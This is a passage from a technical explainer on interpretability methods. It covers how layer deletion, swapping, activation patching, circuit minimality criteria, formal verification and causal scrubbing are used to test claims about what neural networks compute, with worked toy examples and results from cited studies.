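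| Run both in parallel | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$ | 5 | −1 |
| Replace block 2 with a copy of block 1 | $y_1 + f_1(y_1)$, with $y_1 = x + f_1(x)$ | 11 | +5 |

Skipping block 1 lowers the output by 3, although the block itself adds only 2, because block 2 then no longer reaches its threshold.

Since each block doubles the number of paths, deleting 10 of the $n = 54$ blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, yet Veit and colleagues found that the error rate was still only about 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the intact network. Deleting 20 blocks did severe damage. Short paths are more likely to survive, because the share of paths through exactly $k$ blocks that remains after $d$ deletions is

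$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, a path through 5 blocks has a 34 per cent chance of remaining intact, compared with 1.5 per cent for a path through 17 blocks and 0.04 per cent for one through 27. Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights in training, came through paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. When they trained a network with only 23 of its 54 blocks active at each step, its error rate was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent after normal training.

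They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, and the error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are averaged. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this view with a 14-layer network that had ten parallel functions in each block. It reports an error rate of 6.42 per cent, compared with 6.37 and 6.61 per cent for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. This shows that width can replace depth on CIFAR-10, but not that a trained deep network works like a shallow one.

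The comparison with an ensemble is also inexact, because an ensemble's members compute their answers separately. Block 2 processes the sum $x + f_1(x)$ as a whole, and its output is a sum of separate contributions from $x$ and $f_1(x)$ only if $f_2$ is linear. In the example, $f_2(3)$ and $f_2(2)$ are both 0, but $f_2(3 + 2)$ is 1.

### Moving the layers of a transformer

Transformers also have residual connections, and they tolerate similar edits. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. They report that the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy, but that deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia models. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which Lad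 and colleagues take as evidence that some of the network's operations are commutative, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) edited longer stretches of layers, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They skipped the middle layers, reversed them, put them in random order, ran them in parallel and averaged the results, or replaced them with copies of the centre layer. They tested the edited models without retraining them, on science questions, common sense, word prediction and maths problems.

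Running the layers in random order did the least damage, followed by reversing them, running them in parallel and skipping them. Repeating the centre layer was by far the worst edit, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. The other edits hurt maths and reasoning most. In one maths problem, the model with parallel layers set up the right calculations but miscalculated 3 times $16.50 as $50.50.

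Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) confirmed much of this on the same model in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, while looking for ways to run the model faster. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), where lower is better.

| Edit | Layers affected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 |
| Random order | 15–25 | 9.1 |
| All in parallel | 17–27 | 9.3 |
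| Neighbouring pairs in parallel | 4–29 | 9.1 |

Running the layers in pairs reduces the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19, but raises perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1, an increase of about 0.38 nats per token. Calvo González and colleagues call this loss minor, but it is large enough to show that the order of these layers matters. The effect is still much smaller than one might expect if each layer depended closely on the one before.

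### Three explanations for the tolerance

The simplest explanation is that several layers do the same work, so the network can work without some of them. Another is that each layer changes the residual stream so little that the next layer receives almost the same input with or without it. A third is that the layers do different work but use the same directions in the stream for the same information, so a layer could read the output of almost any other.

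A harmless swap can't decide between these explanations. Define the effect of each block on what the other adds as

$$I_{12} = f_2(x + f_1(x)) - f_2(x), \qquad I_{21} = f_1(x + f_2(x)) - f_1(x).$$

Parallel execution changes the output by $-I_{12}$, and a swap changes it by $I_{21} - I_{12}$. If neither block affects the other, both edits leave the output unchanged, even if one block handles grammar and the other arithmetic. A swap therefore tests whether the order of the blocks matters, but gives little evidence about whether they do the same job.

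Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer is a better test of whether they all compute the same function. If they did, the replacement would change nothing. It did more damage than skipping the layers, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. They also found that the repeated layer pushed the hidden states away from their usual range. The experiment rules out that all the middle layers are interchangeable, but a few neighbouring layers could still overlap in function.

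Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared copying one layer's weights into another's position with exchanging the two layers, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. In GPT-2 Medium, copying between neighbouring layers usually did little damage. The divergence was 0.036 nats for layers 4 and 5, taking the worse of the two directions, and below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, but it was 2.60 for the first two layers. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, copying between neighbouring layers produced an average divergence of 1.13, even after Garcia excluded three pairs without a finite result. Exchanging two layers never did more damage than copying in his comparisons.

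The low values in GPT-2 Medium are consistent with redundancy, but two small and unrelated updates could also replace each other without much effect. When Garcia used the two measures to choose which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, exchange led to several times less damage than copying, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two worked about equally well.

To separate redundancy from small updates, a researcher can skip a layer and measure the effect on the later layers and on the output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this in Llama 3.1 70B. For every later layer, they compared the vector it added to the stream with the one it normally adds:

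$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the normal addition of layer $l$ and $\bar\Delta_l$ its addition after the skip. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer needed only in rare cases would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it. However, these late layers mattered as much for the output as earlier ones, which would not be true if other layers could replace them. Csordás and colleagues also found that each layer's addition to the residual stream becomes much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the model, and grows again only in the last few layers. Small, nearly independent updates therefore best explain why the model tolerates skipping layers in its second half. In the first half, skipping a layer changed later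 additions much more, so small updates explain less of the tolerance there. The main results come from only ten maths problems, though they also tested other Llama and Qwen models.

### Feeding a late state into an early layer

Back-patching sends information in the opposite direction. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues developed it in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) to study questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues decoded hidden states into text and found that "John Lennon" usually appears in early layers, at the last token of "Imagine", and "Yoko Ono" appears in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

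The researchers suspected that the model sometimes identifies the first person too late, when the remaining layers might not contain the knowledge needed for the second step, even though earlier layers do. To test this, they ran the prompt and stored the state at one token after a late layer. They then reran the prompt, inserted the stored state at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. The late state has to come from a separate run because an edit can't create a loop within a single forward pass.

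Biran and colleagues tested six models on questions that each model got wrong even though it gave both of the necessary facts correctly when asked for them separately. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and the token. But the test was lenient. A question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, and there are almost 500 combinations with a later source layer in a 32-layer model and more than 3,000 in an 80-layer model. By the same standard, back-patching preserved all the answers that were already correct in every model. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical for answering questions, because only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which.

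The results show that running a late state through earlier layers again can lead to the right answer. They are weaker evidence that those layers supplied the missing fact, because a large disturbance might also make the model drop a wrong answer by chance. To test for this, one could patch in a random vector of the same length at the same place. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a control of this kind for a related edit, which copies states from a run with written-out reasoning into a run that answers directly. It replaces each successful patch with vectors of the same length whose direction shifts gradually from the original to completely random.

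Csordás and colleagues also raise doubts about the broader account of step-by-step recall. They found no evidence that the model uses more of its depth on questions with more steps, although their result was less clear for an individual two-step question than for arithmetic.

### When a layer receives an unfamiliar input

A researcher who uses these edits to infer a layer's normal role has to assume that the layer still performs its usual operation on an unusual input. The layer's weights are the same, but its contribution can be very different. In the two-block example, block 2 normally receives 5 and adds 1. After the swap, it receives 3 and adds nothing, so the output is 5, the same as if block 2 had been skipped. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of switching off a layer for an effect of layer order.

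Lad and colleagues chose deletions that help with this problem. If a swap changes the order of layers 1 to 5 to 1-2-4-3-5, the matching deletion runs 1-2-4-5. These differ only in whether layer 3 runs after layer 4. Since the swap did less harm than the deletion in the middle of the network, the moved layer must still have contributed something useful. This favours a shared coordinate system, because a layer that couldn't read its new input would be unlikely to help, but it doesn't show that the layer contributed as much as usual.

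Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. To test this, they fed the averaged output of the parallel layers back through the same layers. Three rounds worked better than one, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. The averaging itself might explain both results. If each of $M$ layers outputs the stream plus its own update, the average contains only $1/M$ of each update, and about $M$ rounds are needed to restore the full amount. Adding the updates together, as Calvo González and colleagues do, avoids this confound.

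A more direct check is to compare what a layer adds in its new position with what it adds in its normal one. If the two vectors are similar and performance still drops, layer order is the likely cause. If they are very different, the drop may only show that the layer can't handle the new input. The assumption is least safe at the two ends of the network, where Sun and colleagues found that hidden states differ most from those in the middle. Back-patching into the first few layers is therefore especially hard to interpret, even when it produces the right answer.

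## Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

Deletion can test two different claims. Deleting one part of a network tests whether that part is necessary when the rest is intact. Deleting everything outside a chosen circuit, called its complement, tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. If two heads each supply the right name and the model needs only one of them, either is sufficient but neither is necessary. If a later head needs information from both, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

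### Noising and denoising

Researchers who patch activations between two prompts have to choose which run to edit. Suppose the clean prompt is the one about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

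In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), adopts these labels, listing noising under "necessity" and denoising under "sufficiency". Its default is noising.

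"Sufficient" has a weak meaning here, because a denoised activation carries the results of all the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds all four parts. Denoising one part at a time restores the completion only for the neuron, because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. Likewise, denoising the final residual stream restores the output of any language model without showing how the model produced it.

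Deleting the complement is more demanding, because the circuit has to compute its own intermediate values. In the Nobel example, the connections from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron must all stay clean to preserve the completion. Denoising needs only the first and the last, since the head then passes on a clean value by itself.

Like paired resampling, both procedures detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses components that only indicate the answer should be a country, even if the task depends on them.

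### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, associates noising with AND gates and denoising with OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They built all three in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, $H_1$ and $H_2$, that feed a receiver $R$. With $s = H_1 + H_2$, the receiver computes

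$$\text{AND: } \max(0,\, s-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1 - \max(0,\, 1-s), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \max(0,\, s).$$

Each head outputs 1 in the clean run, except that $H_2$ outputs 1.5 for the ADDER gate. The corrupted value is always 0.

| Gate | Clean run | Noise $H_1$ | Noise $H_2$ | Corrupted run | Denoise $H_1$ | Denoise $H_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
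| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Noising either input of the AND gate lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising one input leaves the output at 0, because the other is still corrupted. For the OR gate, noising one input changes nothing, since the other still works, while denoising either one restores the output. Both procedures find both inputs of the ADDER gate.

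Because the gate has only two inputs, noising $H_1$ and denoising $H_2$ put it in the same state, with $H_1$ off and $H_2$ on. The results differ because noising compares this state with the clean run, while denoising compares it with the corrupted run. In a larger network the states also differ, since noising leaves every other component clean and denoising leaves every other component corrupted.

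According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that reproduces the output must include every input of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must also include every input of each ADDER gate, but it must include every input of each OR gate and only one input of each AND gate. A researcher looking for a small, faithful circuit will therefore tend to discard redundant connections, and the choice of which ones to keep is arbitrary.

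### Sorting the connections of GPT-2 small

To find such gates in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues extracted two circuits with the same number of edges, one by noising and the other by denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges.

On the IOI task, Chen and colleagues then removed one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The single-edge results partly follow from how they sorted the edges, so the comparison between one and two removals is better evidence. The sorting also depends on the noising and denoising circuits being similar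 in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these look like AND edges.

OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, which fits the idea that they connect interchangeable backups. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits with both procedures at once, using three search methods on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, and a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing the circuits found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. With one search method, IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found by noising alone differed from each other by about 90 more edges, on average, than the combined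 circuits did.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's output noticeably better than the noising circuits. The combined circuits were more complete, but a researcher who measured only faithfulness would see little reason to prefer them. Chen and colleagues' claim that any circuit is a combination of the three gates is too strong. Switching on an input never lowers the output of any of these gates, so no combination of them can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

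### How Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues introduced the usual three criteria for a circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) in their study of IOI. Their circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at particular token positions, or 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position. It finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

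The heads fall into seven classes. Name movers are the copying heads found by path patching, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the subject, "John". Duplicate-token heads detect the second "John" directly, while previous-token and induction heads detect it together. Negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", and backup name movers take over if the main name movers are deleted. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, so they tested only whether these heads are sufficient when combined with every MLP.

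Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when all heads outside the circuit $C$ are at their mean activations. Wang and colleagues computed these means from prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which removes the information about the repeated name but keeps the grammar. For the full model $M$, $F(M) = 3.56$. Faithfulness compares the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46.$$

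The circuit therefore reproduces 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

This score can't show whether a circuit omits redundant parts. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by an OR gate. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, although the model also runs $C_2$. Their completeness criterion is that the circuit and the model should stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

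$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If a researcher proposes $C_1$ as the circuit and sets $K = C_1$, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still works through $C_2$, so the score is large.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and all the incompleteness scores were small. They then built subsets one node at a time to make the score as large as possible. Scores for these subsets reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest test. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

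A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, shows that faithfulness can be misleading. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But tests on random subsets of heads and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subsets, the two circuits did about equally badly.

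For minimality, every node $v$ in the circuit should matter in at least one situation. The researcher chooses a set $K$ of other nodes to delete first, then measures how much deleting $v$ changes the result:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

All 26 heads passed, with scores of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because a head needs only one suitable $K$ to pass and 1 per cent is a small effect. However, a stricter test that deleted each head only from the intact circuit could reject a backup head because the main heads were still working.

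All three measurements concern one kind of prompt, but Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure on another kind. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With such a sentence, the average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened 0.4 per cent of the time. The successful prediction is further evidence for the proposed procedure, though Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

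### Four strengths of minimality

In the OR example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ together are minimal by Wang and colleagues' criterion, because every node matters once the other subcircuit is gone. Yet deleting all of $C_1$ leaves a faithful circuit. Researchers who want the smallest explanation need a different definition. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, each stronger than the one before. A faithful circuit is:

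- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful;
- subset-minimal if removing any set of components, large or small, makes it unfaithful;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes whose values are combined by XOR, written $\oplus$:

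$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

XOR-ing two equal values gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

| Circuit | What happens when components are removed | Strongest notion it meets |
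|---|---|---|
| $\{v_1, \dots, v_6\}$ | Removing $v_1$ breaks it, removing $v_6$ does not | Quasi-minimal |
| $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ | Any single removal breaks it, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ does not | Locally minimal |
| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Any single removal breaks it, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ does not | Locally minimal |
| $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | Every removal breaks it | Subset-minimal |
| $\{v_1\}$ | Every removal breaks it, and no smaller circuit works | Cardinally minimal |

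Hadad and colleagues present $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but by their definition it is also locally minimal, because each of its five nodes is needed while the other four are present. A correct example is the full set of six nodes, which is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ share no nodes, but each is sufficient to compute the right answer, and neither contains a smaller circuit that is. Deleting either one also destroys the behaviour, because the full network outputs 0 on every input when $v_1$ is set to zero, and also when $v_2$ and $v_4$ are both set to zero. A researcher who finds one of these circuits therefore can't conclude that it is the only mechanism, even if it passes all of these tests.

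### Guarantees over ranges of inputs

All these definitions depend on what counts as faithful. Most studies measure faithfulness on a sample of inputs with one or a few replacement values, so a circuit may fail on an input just outside the sample. In the toy network from earlier sections, $Y = A + 2\max(0, A-2)$ with $A = X$. Suppose a researcher proposes that $A$ alone is the circuit and sets $B$ to 0. The circuit and the network both output 1.9 at $X = 1.9$, but at $X = 2.1$ the network outputs 2.3 and the circuit outputs 2.1.

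Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that cover a continuous range $\mathcal{Z}$ of inputs. Let $f_G$ be the full network, $f_C$ the circuit and $\delta$ the largest acceptable difference. A circuit is input-robust if, with its complement fixed at the constant values $\alpha$,

$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

It is patching-robust if, on each of a chosen set of inputs $x$,

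$$\|f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ that the complement can take on } \mathcal{Z}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the toy circuit is input-robust between 1.7 and 2.0 but not between 1.7 and 2.1. The test for patching robustness at $X = 1$ replaces $B$ with any value it takes on the chosen input range. The circuit passes on the range 0 to 2, where $B$ is always 0. It fails on the range 1 to 3 because $B$ can be as high as 1, which raises the output from 1 to 3.

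Nobody can test every input in a continuous range, so Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the range leads to a forbidden output. A verifier normally checks one network at a time, but faithfulness compares two. They therefore join two copies of the network into one. For input robustness, both copies receive the same input, and they fix every node outside the circuit at a constant in the second copy. The forbidden output is a difference of more than $\delta$ between the copies' outputs. For patching robustness, the copies receive separate inputs, and the first copy supplies the replacement values for the second.

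They tested this on four small image networks. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and filters (units that respond to a local pattern) in the others. For each batch of three images, they removed components one at a time. One version left a component out if the circuit still matched the network on those three images. The other left it out only if the verifier could prove that the circuit matched the network on all images within a small distance of those three.

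| Images | Components in network | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten object classes (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

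The sampled version took less than a second on average. Every certified circuit is robust by construction, so the informative results are how often sampling failed and how few extra components the guarantee required. But three images are a very small sample, and testing on many nearby images might have caught some of the failures with much less computation.

When Hadad and colleagues tested a range of replacement values, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, even the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters on average, which hardly simplifies the network. Each guarantee also covers only three images and inputs close to them, not a whole task.

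### What computational hardness means in practice

Stronger definitions of minimality take more computation to guarantee. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied circuit discovery using complexity theory, which describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Hadad and colleagues cite this work among results showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Adolfi and colleagues also introduced quasi-minimality, which takes much less computation to achieve.

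Their procedure is a binary search. It puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more; otherwise it puts some back. Each step halves the remaining range until the search reaches a component whose removal breaks the circuit. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the costs compare as follows:

| Procedure | Guarantee | Faithfulness tests for 144 heads |
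|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | 8 |
| Repeated passes that remove one component at a time | Locally minimal | Up to about 10,000 |
| Testing every subset | Cardinally minimal | About $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

Even a single test can be hard for a verifier. Exact verification of networks built from functions such as $\max(0, \cdot)$ is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds, and the robustness checks for 1 to 5 per cent of the sampled circuits ended without an answer.

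Hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to analyse. Researchers can also accept a weaker form of minimality, set a time limit and report "unknown" where the verifier fails, or look for a property that makes the problem easier. One such property is monotonicity, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that if monotonicity holds, a single pass of removals gives a subset-minimal circuit. For the heads of GPT-2 small, that pass takes 144 tests.

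The XOR network is not monotonic, since adding $v_2$ to $\{v_1\}$ changes the output. Hadad and colleagues give three conditions that together ensure monotonicity. The circuit must be robust to both inputs and replacement values, the range of replacement values must include the range of inputs, and any combination of activations from different inputs in that range must also occur on some single input. The last condition is demanding, and even the toy network fails it, because $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ never occur together.

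For monotonic cases, Hadad and colleagues also show how to find the smallest circuit without testing every subset. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose deletion breaks the full network. The smallest circuit is the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set. If two heads form an AND gate, the blocking sets are $\{H_1\}$ and $\{H_2\}$, so the circuit must include both heads. If they form an OR gate, the only blocking set is $\{H_1, H_2\}$, so one head is enough. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard too, but modern solvers can often do it.

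An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on circuit size. On the digit network, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some circuits from the single pass matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists in those cases.

### The assumption that single deletions reveal joint roles

A researcher who deletes components one at a time and ranks them by the damage must assume that these single effects show what the components do together. This assumption holds for an ADDER gate. The table compares single and joint deletions for the three gates and for a pair of nodes that cancel each other. The network with the cancelling pair is adapted from one of Hadad and colleagues' proofs. It computes $y = v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, and all three nodes equal 1 when the input is 1.

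| Structure | Change after deleting the first | Change after deleting the second | Change after deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER gate | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| AND gate | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cancelling pair ($v_1$, $v_2$) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Single deletions count the AND gate's effect twice and miss the OR gate's effect altogether. In the cancelling pair, deleting either component alone makes the output wrong, so a procedure that removes one component at a time keeps both, although the network works just as well with both removed.

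GPT-2 small can still do the IOI task when any single MLP after the first layer is deleted, but Wang and colleagues found that it fails when all of these MLPs are deleted together. A ranking based on single deletions would suggest that none of them matters much.

Adding denoising helps with OR gates, but in some structures both noising and denoising miss components that matter. In a majority vote among three identical heads, noising one head never changes the result, and denoising one head in a corrupted run restores only one of the two correct votes needed. All three heads look irrelevant when tested individually, and only an experiment on two or more at once can show that they matter.

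GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the numbers grow quickly for larger groups or for edges. Researchers must therefore choose which groups to delete. Heads with the same function are sensible to delete together because Chen and colleagues found that OR gates mostly combine such heads. But in the IOI circuit, deleting whole classes of heads exposed no serious gap, and the subsets that exposed one mostly mixed heads from different classes.

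## Testing a complete hypothesis by rewriting the graph

Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit assigns a function to each class of attention heads, such as detecting the repeated name. Deleting everything outside the circuit tests the list of heads but not their functions, because the score would be the same even if every assigned function were wrong.

A claim about what a component does implies which of its activations can be swapped for one another. If a head only detects whether "John" occurs twice, its activation from one sentence with a repeated "John" should work equally well in another such sentence. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both use these predictions to test a whole hypothesis.

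### The three parts of a hypothesis

In causal scrubbing, a researcher writes the hypothesis as a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is the graph of the model, rewritten in any form that gives the same outputs on the dataset;
- $I$ is an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand;
- $c$ is a mapping that pairs each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have an edge between the corresponding nodes.

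Any node of $G$ not paired with a node in $I$ counts as unimportant. The mapping pairs nodes but doesn't translate their values, so it needn't specify which activation means "true". The test depends only on which inputs give a feature the same value.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues explain the method with a model that reads three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Its nodes $A$, $B$ and $C$ each read all three numbers and feed $D$, which gives the answer. Under the hypothesis, $A$ represents whether $z_1 > 3$, $B$ represents whether $z_2 > 3$, $D$ represents whether at least one of these is true, and neither $C$ nor $z_3$ matters.

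### Replacing activations from the output backwards

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it looks for other inputs that should produce an equivalent activation and picks one at random. One pass could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say $(5, 6, 7)$, whose correct label is "true".
2. The feature for $D$ is true on this input, so draw any input on which it is also true, say $(8, 0, 4)$.
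3. On $(8, 0, 4)$, the feature for $A$ is true and the feature for $B$ is false. For $A$, draw an input with $z_1 > 3$, say $(4, 9, 1)$. For $B$, draw one with $z_2 \le 3$, say $(2, 1, 6)$.
4. Compute $A$ with $z_1 = 4$, taking the other two numbers from a random input. Compute $B$ with $z_2 = 1$ in the same way, and compute $C$ on a random input of its own.
5. Pass the three activations to $D$ and compare its answer with the reference label.

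The model has now produced one answer from pieces of five inputs, none of which has to be the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still "true". The researcher repeats the procedure many times and averages the loss.

Path patching gives each path either the original input or an unrelated one. Causal scrubbing can also use an input that agrees with the original on one feature, which lets it test what a node represents.

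### Percentage of loss recovered

To put the result on a scale, researchers compare the scrubbed loss with the model's normal loss and with its loss when its outputs are randomly matched with the labels:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{scrubbed loss} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{shuffled loss} - \text{normal loss}}.$$

In the toy network, suppose $X$ is 1, 3 or 4, equally often. Then $B = \max(0, X-2)$ is 0, 1 or 2, and $Y = A + 2B$ is 1, 5 or 8. The loss is squared error, with the network's normal outputs as the correct answers. Under each hypothesis below, $A$ represents the exact value of $X$, and only the claim about $B$ differs.

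| Claim about $B$ | Inputs that can replace one another | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| It represents the amount by which $X$ exceeds 2 | None | 0 | 100% |
| It represents only whether $X$ exceeds 2 | 3 and 4 | 1.33 | 92% |
| It is unimportant | 1, 3 and 4 | 5.33 | 68% |

The shuffled loss is 16.44. With such a high baseline, even a hypothesis that ignores $B$ recovers 68 per cent. The claim that $B$ represents the exact value of $X$ also scores 100 per cent because, like the correct claim, it permits no swaps.

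*Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage can exceed 100 or be negative, so it isn't a true fraction. It is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses. The percentage also compares only average losses, so a hypothesis doesn't have to explain each of the model's random errors. Resampling an unexplained error term moves the errors to other inputs but leaves the average loss about the same. But averaging also lets improvements on some inputs hide damage on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this in their path-patching score by averaging the absolute change in loss.

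### Why the swaps are as random as possible

A researcher who picked the swaps by hand could choose ones that barely disturb the network. Causal scrubbing removes this choice. In the treeified graph, each path has its own copy of the input, and many distributions over these copies would be compatible with a hypothesis. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the algorithm uses the maximum-entropy (most random) distribution that gives every node in the interpretation graph its normal joint distribution of input values.

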